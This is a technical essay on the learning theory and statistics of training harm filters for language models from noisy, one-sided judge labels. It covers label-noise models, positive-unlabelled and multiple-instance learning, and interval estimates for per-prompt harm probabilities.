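In *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird studied the simplest case, in which each label is flipped independently with the same probability η, below 1/2. Their example is a customs officer who learns to spot smugglers by searching travellers, but sometimes overlooks a stash or blames a traveller for someone else's contraband. If there were no errors, the officer could pick any rule that fits every case seen so far. Because errors may leave no such rule, Angluin and Laird pick the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

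This works because errors at a constant rate leave the correct rule in front. Suppose a candidate rule differs from the correct one on a fraction d of inputs. It disagrees with a recorded label when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. The chance of this is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a fraction η of labels. A rule with an error above ε disagrees with more than η + ε(1 − 2η). The errors have shrunk the gap between good and bad rules by a factor of 1 − 2η, and the learner needs more labels to see it. For N candidate rules, it is enough to have

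m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labels, where an upper bound on η will do if the exact rate is unknown. Take a million candidate rules, an error of at most 5% and a 1% chance of failure. With perfect labels, 369 examples are enough. The bound rises to about 42,000 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 1.5 million at 0.45. At 0.5 the labels are coin tosses and carry no information.

The learner doesn't need to know the flip rate in advance. Angluin and Laird first guess that the rate is at most 1/4 and test this against the lowest rate of disagreement they observe between a candidate rule and the labels. If the guess fails, they try 3/8, then 7/16 and so on. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) adds that the number of labels needed then scales with the true flip rate as it would if the learner had known that rate. Computation can be a bigger obstacle than data, because finding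 the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be infeasible even when every candidate is just a list of conditions joined by "and".

Ten years later, *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) gave a general way around that obstacle. Kearns considered algorithms that never look at individual examples and use only estimated proportions, such as the share of prompts that mention a song and have a harmful label. If labels are flipped at a constant rate η and the true share of harmful labels in some group is s, the recorded share is η + s(1 − 2η), so anyone who knows η can solve for s. Kearns proved that every class of rules that such an algorithm can learn efficiently from clean labels can also be learned efficiently from labels with a constant flip rate below 1/2. Nearly every learning method known at the time could be put in this form. The notable exception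 was a method for learning parity rules, which depend on whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd or even.

Kearns also let the flip rate change over time, provided that it stays below 1/2 on average and doesn't depend on the inputs. A filter can therefore still learn from a judge who is careless for an afternoon, as long as the carelessness affects all prompts alike. He warned that when errors depend on the input, efficient learning seems possible in far fewer cases, unless the dependence has a natural structure that a learner can exploit.

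Kearns and Schapire point out that a yes-or-no rule whose labels are flipped at a constant rate η is a probabilistic concept with only two values. The probability of a yes label, c(x), is 1 − η where the rule's answer is yes and η where it is no. If a model estimates c(x) accurately enough to tell these two values apart, predicting yes whenever the estimate is above 1/2 recovers the rule. But harm probabilities are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, so a constant flip rate describes a judge who sometimes chooses the wrong label by mistake much better than it describes a language model's sampling.

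### Error rates that vary from prompt to prompt

In the next model, the flip rate can vary between inputs in any way, even one chosen to mislead the learner, as long as it never exceeds a fixed bound η. Learning theorists call this model Massart noise, after a 2006 paper by Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec, although Sloan and Rivest had defined an equivalent model in the 1980s.

Harm labels always fit this model at a cut of 1/2, where a prompt's true label is its more likely verdict. A draw then contradicts the true label with probability equal to the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), which is never above 1/2. For example, if no prompt has a harm probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the bound η is 0.3.

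The number of labels needed is not the main difficulty. *Noise in Classification* (2020) compares how many labels it takes to come within ε of the best linear classifier with d features. This number is proportional to d/ε when the flip rate is constant or bounded below 1/2, and to d/ε² when nothing is known about how the labels arise. At ε = 0.01, the first case needs about 100 times fewer labels than the second, ignoring constants.

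The difficulty is computational. Much of the research concerns halfspaces, which are rules that multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and output yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Classifiers that read a model's internal state often have this form. Diakonikolas and Kane recount in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2021) that until 2019 nobody knew an efficient algorithm that could guarantee even 49% error when every flip rate was at most 1%. An algorithm published that year guarantees an error just above η, the maximum flip rate. But the best possible error is the average flip rate, which can be far below η.

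Diakonikolas and Kane proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain constant fraction of η. Nasser and Tiegel, in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022), showed that such an algorithm cannot guarantee any error below η itself, even if almost all labels are correct. Suppose that 1% of prompts have a flip rate of 0.3 and the rest have none. The best halfspace mispredicts 0.3% of labels, but with enough features and an unfavorable distribution of prompts, an efficient statistical-query algorithm may still mispredict 30%. Kearns's correction no longer helps, because there is no single flip rate to solve for.

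These are worst-case results, and in practice the prompts are unlikely to be arranged so awkwardly.

*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) summarises what is possible when the features follow a Gaussian distribution. For halfspaces whose threshold is zero, an algorithm can come within ε of the best possible error in a time that grows as a fixed power of d/ε, where d is the number of features. For other halfspaces, the time grows as d raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), so the power rises with the accuracy required. The hardness results still show that a bound on the flip rates guarantees little without some assumption about the prompts.

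### Why the cut at one half survives and others do not

In the models so far, each input had one true label. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), allow the true label to be random as well, which makes it possible to separate the target model's sampling from the judge's mistakes. A draw for prompt x is truly harmful with probability p(x). The judge then records the wrong verdict with probability f(x), which may vary between prompts but is always below 1/2 and is the same for harmful and harmless draws. The chance q(x) that the recorded label is 1 is

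q(x) = p(x)(1 − f(x)) + (1 − p(x))f(x) = f(x) + p(x)(1 − 2f(x)).

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

q(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) × (p(x) − 1/2).

Since 1 − 2f(x) is positive, q(x) is above 1/2 exactly when p(x) is. The best classifier for the recorded labels is therefore also the best for the true ones, even if nobody knows f. Menon and colleagues also show that an imperfect classifier's excess error on true labels is at most its excess error on recorded labels divided by 1 − 2f_max, where f_max is the highest flip rate. If f_max is 0.2, the excess error on true labels is at most 1.7 times that on recorded labels, and if f_max is 0.45, it is at most 10 times.

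One experiment tested two learning methods on handwritten digits, with more label errors for the digits that were harder to tell apart. With 30% of the training labels reversed, the methods still told 6s from 7s with 94% and 96% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. This was the favourable case, because every digit had a definite true label and the classification threshold was 1/2.

At any other cut the result fails. Because q(x) rises with p(x) for a given flip rate, the builder can find the right cut on recorded labels by setting p(x) = t in the formula for q(x). A prompt has p(x) > t exactly when

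q(x) > t + f(x)(1 − 2t).

The last term vanishes only at t = 1/2. Everywhere else, the right cut depends on the prompt's own flip rate.

| Intended cut on p(x) | Cut on recorded labels, f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.059 | 0.206 |

For a threshold of 0.01, a builder should block a prompt with a judge error rate f of 0.05 when more than 5.9% of its recorded labels are 1, and a prompt with f = 0.2 when more than 20.6% are. No single cutoff works for both kinds of prompt. A cutoff of 5.9% blocks every prompt with f = 0.2, including those that never yield harm, because judge errors alone give them a recorded rate of 20%. A cutoff of 20.6% passes prompts with f = 0.05 and harm probabilities as high as 17%.

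When flip rates differ between prompts, the recorded rates can put the prompts in the wrong order. A prompt with harm probability p = 0.10 and flip rate f = 0.05 is recorded as harmful 14% of the time, while a harmless prompt with f = 0.2 is recorded as harmful 20% of the time. Menon and colleagues prove that the recorded rates keep the right order if, roughly, the judge errs most on prompts with harm probabilities near 1/2 and less and less towards 0 and 1. That condition may be reasonable within one kind of request, but it is less so across kinds, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that one model judge was much more consistent on violent requests than on regulated advice.

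### Errors that depend on the true verdict

Real judges may also miss harm more often than they raise false alarms, or the reverse. Larsen's two judges suggest how large the difference could be. If the Claude judge's verdicts on full compliance were all correct, the Llama judge missed 51% of the full compliances and wrongly labeled 1.7% of the other answers as full compliance. Neither judge is known to be right, but flip rates this unequal would make even the cut at 1/2 unreliable. A prompt that truly produced full compliance in 80% of draws would have a recorded rate of only 39%, below the cut.

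Im and Grigas, in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023), proved that when flip rates can depend on both the input and the true label, no amount of noisy data is enough in general to reach the best possible error. Suppose the two flip rates for each input sum to at most ρ, where ρ is below 1. Then for any learning method and any number of noisy labels, there is a case in which the expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least ρ/16. With ρ = 0.4, that gap is at least 2.5 percentage points.

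The proof uses three inputs. One is always positive, one is always negative, and the third differs between two possible worlds. With ρ = 0.4, the third input is positive 62.5% of the time in the first world, where the noise turns a fifth of its positive labels negative. In the second world, it is positive 37.5% of the time, and the noise turns a fifth of its negative labels positive. In both worlds, exactly half of its recorded labels are positive. The best prediction for this input is positive in the first world and negative in the second, but a learner that sees only recorded labels cannot tell which world it is in.

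Im and Grigas's lower bound holds even under two conditions that help the learner: some inputs have certain labels, and true probabilities are not concentrated too closely around 1/2. It does assume that the learner has no clean labels and no other knowledge of how the errors arise. They also show that simply minimising errors on the noisy labels gives an excess error of at most 3ρ once the sample is large, and conclude that this method is optimal. It is optimal only in the sense that both bounds are proportional to ρ. The upper bound is 48 times the lower one, and at ρ = 0.4 it provides no guarantee because it exceeds 1.

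The same problem arises with simpler errors when the threshold is low. Suppose 5% of a prompt's recorded labels are 1. The prompt could yield harm in 5% of draws and the judge be perfect, or the prompt could never yield harm and the judge err 5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.01, the filter should block the prompt in the first case and pass it in the second. More labels from the same judge can't distinguish the two cases, but a separate measurement of the judge's error rate can.

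Cheng, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017), show how to train a classifier when only upper limits on the two flip rates are known. Suppose the judge misses at most 30% of harmful draws and wrongly flags at most 10% of harmless ones. A prompt's harm probability must then be below 1/2 if its recorded rate is below 0.35, and above 1/2 if its recorded rate is above 0.55. Cheng and colleagues relabel prompts that meet either condition and obtain fresh, reliable labels for some of the prompts in between. Without fresh labels, the classifier would never learn from those uncertain prompts.

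At a threshold of 0.01, the same reasoning gives a different uncertain range. A prompt's harm probability must be below the threshold if its recorded rate is below 0.007, and above the threshold if its recorded rate is above 0.109. Most of the prompts that worry a cautious builder probably have recorded rates between these two values.

### How a low threshold turns correct labels into errors

The judge is the only source of error at low thresholds discussed so far. A builder can introduce a much larger error by treating the outcome label as a noisy version of "this prompt should be blocked".

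Suppose a prompt should be blocked if its harm probability p(x) is above 0.01. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.05 then has a true label of 1, but a perfect judge will label it harmless in 95% of draws, so the prompt's flip rate is 0.95. Every prompt with a harm probability between 0.01 and 0.5 has a flip rate above 1/2. The guarantees for constant noise, for Massart noise and for the symmetric errors that Menon and colleagues studied all require flip rates below 1/2, so none of them applies. The model of Im and Grigas permits a flip rate of 0.95, but its upper bound on the excess error is then far above 1.

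More data makes the outcome worse, because a learner that minimises disagreements with the labels becomes more likely to pass prompts that occasionally yield harm. Among a thousand similar prompts with p = 0.05, about 50 get a harmful label. A rule that passes them all disagrees with about 50 labels, while a rule that blocks them all disagrees with about 950, so the learner will pass them all.

Angluin and Laird gave a small example in 1988 in which a wrong rule fits noisy labels better than the correct one. There are two inputs, a and b, and the correct label for both is positive. Input a makes up 10% of examples, and its recorded label is flipped with probability 0.6. Input b makes up the other 90%, with a flip probability of 0.48. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of recorded labels, while a rule that labels b correctly but labels a as negative disagrees with only 47.2%. This happens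 even though the average flip rate is below 1/2.

The builder can avoid this problem by treating each label as a random draw, with p as the prompt's probability of harm. A prompt with p = 0.05 should get a harmful label in 5% of draws, so the 50 harmful labels and the 950 harmless ones are all correct. The filter learns a score near 0.05, which the builder then compares with 0.01. A training method that discards labels that look out of place might remove the 50 harmful ones, which are the only evidence of risk.

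With the probability approach, more labels bring the filter closer to the right answer, provided that the training method can represent how risk varies between prompts. The approach does not remove the judge's errors. The filter learns q(x) from the recorded labels, and converting q(x) into p(x) requires an estimate of the judge's flip rates. Scores near the threshold must also still be accurate.

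### What links one prompt to another

Because a single outcome label gives so little information about its prompt, the learner has to pool labels from similar prompts. Every positive result above depends on some assumption about which prompts are similar.

Kearns and Schapire state the assumption explicitly, arguing that days with nearly the same weather readings should have nearly the same chance of rain, and students with similar records should have similar chances of admission. For their block algorithm, they assume that the probability of harm rises with one known number. For another algorithm, they assume a list of tests, in which the first test a prompt meets determines its harm probability. The list might give 0.40 to requests for song lyrics, 0.05 to any remaining requests about malware and 0.001 to everything else. If the probabilities fall from the top of the list to the bottom,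 the algorithm can find the test whose prompts have the largest share of harmful labels, put it first, set those prompts aside and repeat the process to find the next test.

The theory of label noise needs an assumption about the correct rule, such as that it belongs to a finite set of candidates or is a halfspace. When flip rates vary across prompts, it also helps to know how they vary. For instance, if a judge's error rate depends only on the topic, a builder can measure it once per topic instead of once per prompt.

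A filter built on a neural network has no such list or formula. It pools prompts that the network represents similarly, so its scores are accurate only if those prompts have similar harm probabilities. The probabilities may differ, because a small change of wording can change how the target model responds. If the network cannot distinguish a group of prompts that never yield harm from an equally large group that yields it in 2% of draws, the filter will learn a score of 0.01 for all of them, however many single draws the builder collects.

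## Learning when harm is proof and harmlessness is not

A prompt that never yields harm and a prompt that yields it in 2% of draws will usually get the same label, "harmless". With a perfect judge, one harmful draw proves that a prompt can yield harm. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, one harmless draw only lowers the chance that a prompt is the risky kind from 50% to 49.5%. Ten harmless draws lower it to 45%, and a hundred to 12%.

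Researchers have developed two theories for learning from one-sided evidence. Positive-unlabelled learning treats harmless answers as missing information, while multiple-instance learning treats a prompt as a collection of answers and counts it as harmful if any answer is harmful. Both theories fit language models less well than they first seem to.

### Known positives and unknowns

The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the diseases a patient doesn't have. A record with no mention of diabetes may belong to a patient without diabetes or to one who has it but was never tested.

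Similarly, a prompt is positive if it can yield harm, and we record it as positive if the judge marks at least one of its k draws harmful. The propensity e(x) is the chance that a positive prompt x is recorded as positive.

Most methods assume that the propensity e(x) is the same for every positive example. The recorded rate is then the true rate multiplied by a constant, so a classifier trained on the records ranks examples correctly, and dividing its scores by the constant gives the true probabilities. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) proposes a weaker assumption that lets the propensity depend on an example's features. For instance, a patient with severe symptoms is more likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis.

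Harm labels need the weaker assumption, because the propensity is just the k-attempt harm probability:

e(x) = 1 − (1 − p(x))^k

With one draw per prompt, e(x) equals p(x). With ten draws, a prompt with a harm probability of 0.40 has an e(x) of 0.99, one at 0.05 has an e(x) of 0.40, and one at 0.001 has an e(x) of 0.01. After 10,000 draws, all three values are above 0.999. A constant propensity is therefore a reasonable approximation only for prompts whose harm probability is well above 1/k.

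### Weighting the harmful draws

If the propensities are known, they can be used to correct for uneven recording. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, weight each recorded positive by 1/e(x). A recorded positive with a propensity of 0.05 stands for 20 positive prompts, 19 of which are among the apparently harmless ones. The method counts it as 20 positives and subtracts 19 from the negatives.

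To see why this works, let L₁ be the cost of the filter's score for a prompt if the prompt is positive, and L₀ the cost if it is negative. The expected cost that the method assigns to a positive prompt is

e × [(1/e)L₁ + (1 − 1/e)L₀] + (1 − e)L₀ = L₁.

A perfect judge never gives a negative prompt a harmful record, so a negative prompt always contributes L₀. On average, the filter's training loss is therefore the same as it would be if every prompt's class were known.

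Suppose a builder samples one output from each of 300 prompts, 100 at each of three harm probabilities. All 300 prompts can yield harm, so the correct count of prompts that can yield harm is 100 in each group.

| Harm probability | Expected harmful records | Estimate with a constant propensity | Average estimate with each prompt's own propensity | Standard deviation of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
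| 0.40 | 40 | 266 | 100 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 33 | 100 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 100 | 316 |

Using a constant propensity of 0.15, the average over the three groups, greatly overcounts the riskiest group and almost erases the least risky one. Individual weights are right on average, but any single estimate for the least risky group is far off. There is a 90% chance that the group produces no harmful draw, which makes the estimate zero. A single harmful draw makes it 1,000, ten times the size of the group.

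*Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (Coudray, Keribin and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much small propensities can increase a learner's error, and proves that the bound is close to the best possible. As *Beyond Myopia* (2023) states it, the excess error is at most proportional to √(V/(n × e_min)), where n is the number of examples, V measures how complex the candidate rules are and e_min is the smallest propensity. By this formula, if the smallest propensity falls from 0.40 to 0.001, the learner needs 400 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

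Choosing which prompts to label doesn't avoid this problem. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that picks its own examples, but gets an answer only if the example is positive and a coin with success rate ω lands heads. The number of requests in the paper's guarantee grows as 1/ω. The coin is tossed only once per example, so asking again gives no new information. Someone building a filter is better off, because each new response sampled from the same prompt is a new toss.

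The larger problem is that the weights require the propensity e(x). A hospital may know from its testing protocol how likely it was to catch a given case. But a builder who knew a prompt's propensity after k draws could solve the formula above for p(x) and would have nothing left to estimate. Guessing the propensity is risky, especially guessing too low. If the true value is 0.05, 100 positive prompts count as 200 on average when the builder uses 0.025, and as 50 when the builder uses 0.10.

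### Why the labels cannot separate class from propensity

The learner may have trouble working out the propensity from the data, because the records reveal only a product. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, write it as s(x) = e(x)y(x), where s(x) is the chance that an example with features x is recorded as positive, e(x) is the propensity, and y(x) is the chance that the example is truly positive.

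Suppose 10% of the prompts in some group have a harmful record. Every prompt in the group might be able to yield harm, each with a 10% chance of showing it, or only 10% might be able to, and all of those did. The records would fit equally well if half the prompts could yield harm and each had a 20% chance of showing it, or if a fifth could and each had a 50% chance. Rejchel and colleagues call separating the two factors, the share of prompts that can yield harm and the chance that such a prompt shows it, "clearly impossible in general", and more records of the same kind don't help.

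Every method therefore adds an assumption. Rejchel and colleagues assume that both factors are logistic functions of the features. This determines the two factors but not which is which, so the method also needs a condition on the sizes of the coefficients to tell them apart. Bekker and Davis assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features and that the builder knows which ones.

Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, show how much a method's performance can depend on that knowledge. They simulated 4,000 patients with four features: two determined who had a disease, and two determined how soon doctors diagnosed it. A method did nearly as well as a classifier trained on the true classes when they specified which features drove the propensity, but it failed completely when they let it use all four features for the propensity.

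A harm filter looks much more like the failed case. The wording that makes a prompt able to yield harm also determines how often it does so, and the propensity has no separate features of its own. Bekker and colleagues report encouraging results on eight datasets, where their method usually beat methods that assume a constant propensity. But they added artificial features to control the propensities, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. With one draw per prompt, a propensity of 0.2 means that a fifth of the prompt's answers are harmful, and most of the prompts a builder worries about probably yield harm far less often.

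### A prompt as a bag of answers

Multiple-instance learning began with drug design. A molecule can take several shapes, and it works as a drug if any of them binds to the target. Chemists can test the molecule but can't tell which shape bound. In multiple-instance learning, the molecule is called a bag and its shapes are called instances. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. For a harm filter, the bag would be the prompt's k answers.

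*A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) showed that this problem can be turned into learning with one-sided label noise. One way is to pick one instance at random from each bag and give it the bag's label. A positive instance always gets the right label, because its bag must be positive too, but a negative instance gets the wrong label whenever another instance in its bag is positive. Any efficient method that tolerates errors of this kind at a constant rate can then learn from bags.

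The error rate is constant only if all instances, in every bag, are independent draws from one distribution. Answers to prompts don't meet this condition, because answers to a single prompt are independent of each other but different prompts have different distributions. The error rate therefore varies by prompt again. In a bag of ten answers, a harmless answer gets a wrong label 99% of the time if the prompt's harm probability is 0.40, and 0.9% of the time if it is 0.001.

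*Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) removes the independence condition and allows any distribution over bags. It proves that the number of bags a learner needs grows only logarithmically with the largest bag size. To make learning efficient, it requires an ordinary learner that can find a nearly optimal rule among those that make no mistakes on negative instances. The algorithm gives each instance its bag's label, reweights the instances and passes them to this learner.

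The resulting rule for bags may be only slightly better than guessing. Sabato and Tishby measure this by the rule's edge, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect rule. If some rule in the class labels every training bag correctly and the ordinary learner makes no error of its own, the edge is at least 1/(2r − 1), where r is the largest bag size. For bags of ten, that is 1/19, or about 47% error. Boosting, a standard technique, then combines many such rules into an accurate one. It is guaranteed to work after a number of rounds proportional to the square of 2r − 1, so going from ten answers per prompt to fifty multiplies the rounds by about 27.

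Even so, the result solves a different problem from the builder's. A rule for bags has to read the answers, which a prompt filter never sees. Sabato and Tishby also point out that bag labels don't generally reveal which instances are positive. If every bag contains one harmful and one harmless answer, every bag is positive and the labels don't distinguish the two kinds of answer. The theory would suit a developer who knows that a user reported a conversation but not which answer prompted the report. A builder whose judge has read each sampled answer already has individual labels. Reducing them to one bag label would remove the difference between a prompt with one harmful answer in fifty and a prompt with twenty.

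Keeping the average, which for a prompt estimates p(x), preserves that difference and also has theoretical support. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (Goel and Klivans, 2017) gives efficient algorithms for bags whose instances are not identically distributed, under conditions on the form of the underlying rule. When a bag's label is the average of its instances' labels, the bounds do not depend on the bag size.

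### Almost every prompt could yield harm

Both theories assume that some examples are truly negative, but for a sampling model there may be hardly any. The formula that converts scores into token probabilities never gives exactly zero, so at any temperature above zero every token has some chance of coming next. A model that receives only the word "hello" therefore has some probability of replying with instructions for a bomb. If the instructions take 200 tokens and each has a chance of one in a million, the probability is 10⁻¹²⁰⁰. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens can make it exactly zero, but then whether a prompt counts as positive depends on the chosen cutoff.

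If every prompt is positive, prompts differ only in their propensity. With one draw per prompt, the propensity is p(x), so positive-unlabelled learning estimates the same quantity the builder could have estimated from the start.

Angell and colleagues found the same thing at less extreme probabilities when they compared one greedy answer to each of 313 requests with 10,000 sampled ones. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, another small open model, from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama 3.2 1B. Llama 3.1 8B had fewer such requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first but more after 1,000 draws, so which model looked safer could also depend on the number of draws. Using a method for estimating very rare events, the researchers put the probability that Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully at 5 × 10⁻¹², or one harmful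 answer in 200 billion.

Medical researchers can check whether they have followed patients long enough to distinguish those who will never be diagnosed from those who have not been diagnosed yet. Weng and Engelhard explain that the curve of diagnoses over time should level off, which suggests that the patients still undiagnosed will stay that way. The equivalent check here is to plot the share of prompts with at least one harmful draw against the number of draws. That share kept rising with more draws for all five of Angell and colleagues' models. Even a plateau would be weak evidence that the remaining prompts never yield harm, since a prompt with a harm probability of one in 100,000 has a 90% chance of producing no harm in 10,000 draws.

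Ecologists have argued about a similar problem. Seeing an animal shows that it lives at a site, but a surveyor who sees none may have missed it. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, found that when abundance varies between sites and affects detection, the standard correction for missed animals can be about as biased as no correction. A reply, *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, attributes this result to a scenario in which the species is virtually undetectable at some occupied sites, and shows that the correction does much better in other scenarios. The reply's argument is fair for animal surveys, but harm filters usually face the near-undetectable scenario, because many prompts can yield harm and almost never do.

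### What a cut-off does to the proof

If a prompt counts as positive only when p(x) is above some cut-off, such as 0.01, there are real negatives, but a harmful draw no longer proves that a prompt is positive. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.005 is below the cut-off and still has a 4.9% chance of at least one harmful record in ten draws. Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that negatives are never recorded as positive, so its guarantees no longer apply as they stand.

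A harmful record is also not proof if the judge can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, about 40% of the prompts that never yield harm will be flagged at least once in fifty draws. *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* reports that in surveys of pikas, small mammals related to rabbits, estimated occupancy rose by 9% when the model did not account for false detections.

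One harmful draw can still be strong evidence that a prompt is above the cut-off if the cut-off is high and few prompts are near it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.1, and the harm probability is 0.0005 for 90% of prompts and 0.30 for the other 10%. With three draws per prompt and a perfect judge, 98% of the prompts with a harmful draw are above the cut-off. About 4% of the prompts without a harmful draw are also above it, so the builder should not treat them as confirmed negatives. The builder can also stop drawing from a prompt after its first harmful answer, which takes 3.3 draws on average for the riskier prompts.

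The same rule does badly with a worse judge or with more draws. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then after three draws only 70% of the prompts with a harmful record are above the cut-off. With a perfect judge but 1,000 draws per prompt, the figure falls to 22%, because 39% of the safer prompts produce harm at least once. The counts still distinguish the two groups easily, since the riskier prompts have about 300 harmful answers each and the safer ones usually have none or one.

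At a cut-off of 0.01, one harmful draw is weak evidence that the filter should block a prompt, even if the judge makes no errors. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.02, which the filter should block, is only four times as likely to produce a harmful draw as a prompt with a harm probability of 0.005, which it should pass. To tell these prompts apart, the builder has to estimate p(x) from the number of harmful draws and the total number of draws.

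## Estimating the harm probability of one prompt

To estimate p(x), a builder can draw n answers to the same prompt at fixed settings and compute h/n, where h is the number of answers the judge marks harmful. With a perfect judge, this estimate is right on average, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a prompt with a harm probability of 0.01, 300 answers give a standard error of 0.0057, more than half the probability being estimated.

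For small p, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(np), so relative precision depends on np, the expected number of harmful draws. A standard error of about 10% of p requires about 100 harmful draws, or roughly 10,000 total draws at p = 0.01 and a million at p = 0.0001.

### Intervals around a count

The textbook 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If 3 of 20 draws are harmful, it runs from −0.6% to 30.6%, which includes impossible values. If no draw is harmful, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to just 0, wrongly implying that 20 harmless draws prove the prompt safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this interval for small samples for this reason.

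The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the p at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the p at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time. For 3 harmful draws in 20, the limits are 3.2% and 37.9%.

When no draw is harmful, only the upper limit matters, so the whole 5% can go to that side. All n draws are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives

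upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 5 clean draws the bound is 45%. It falls to 14% after 20, about 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. Some researchers keep the two-sided version even when the count is zero, which gives 52% after 5 draws. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.

A builder who wants 95% confidence that a prompt's harm probability is below a threshold of 0.01 needs about 300 draws with no harmful outputs. Many acceptable prompts will fail this test. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.005 passes only 22% of the time, and one with a harm probability of 0.001 passes only 74% of the time.

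Statisticians disagree about whether the exact interval's guaranteed coverage justifies its width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the interval as guaranteed to cover the true value at the stated rate, but conservative. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are common, narrower alternatives. The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each candidate value of p instead of at the estimate, and the Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. These two scored best on simulated yes-or-no data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), under a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true value.

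That is good advice for comparing two models on a benchmark. It is less good for certifying a prompt as safe, because the upper bound of a narrower interval can fall below the true harm probability. After five clean draws, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 35%. A prompt with p = 0.40 produces five clean draws 7.8% of the time, so for that prompt the bound is too low more often than the nominal 5%. The exact bound of 45% would still cover it.

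These intervals also assume that the builder fixed the number of draws in advance. If the builder instead stops at the first harmful answer, one divided by the number of draws overestimates p on average. At p = 0.01 this estimate averages 0.047, nearly five times too high, because runs that end early produce very large estimates. To remove the bias, the builder can draw until the r-th harmful answer, with r at least 2, and estimate p as (r − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the total number of draws.

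### Pooling prompts to steady small samples

For a training set of many thousands of prompts, the builder may only be able to draw five responses per prompt. The raw estimate of a prompt's harm probability can then only be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. Results from the other prompts can show that both 0 and 0.2 are implausible for most prompts. If 2% of all draws in the set are harmful, a prompt with one harmful draw in five probably has a true harm probability below 0.2, and a prompt with none probably has one above 0.

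A Beta distribution puts this into numbers. It describes how p varies across prompts, with a density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α + β). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses it for the chance that an attack succeeds. If the distribution before any draws (the prior) is Beta(α, β), then after h harmful draws in n the distribution for that prompt is Beta(α + h, β + n − h), and the new estimate is

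(α + h) / (α + β + n).

A Beta(α, β) prior acts like α + β earlier draws, α of which were harmful. With a Beta(0.1, 4.9) prior, whose mean is 0.02, the estimate after five draws is 0.1/10 = 0.01 for a prompt with no harmful draws and 1.1/10 = 0.11 for a prompt with one. After 500 draws, the prior has little effect on the estimate.

This prior puts 61% of prompts below a harm probability of 0.001 and 6% above 0.1, roughly what one would expect from a model that reliably refuses most requests and is inconsistent on a few. The builder chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. If every prompt had p = 0.02, about 0.4% of prompts would show two or more harmful draws in five. Under Beta(0.1, 4.9), about 2.0% would, although the overall rate of harm is the same. The excess of prompts with repeated harmful draws is the evidence that risk varies between prompts. Detecting it requires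 at least two draws per prompt, because with one draw each, every Beta distribution with a mean of 0.02 fits equally well.

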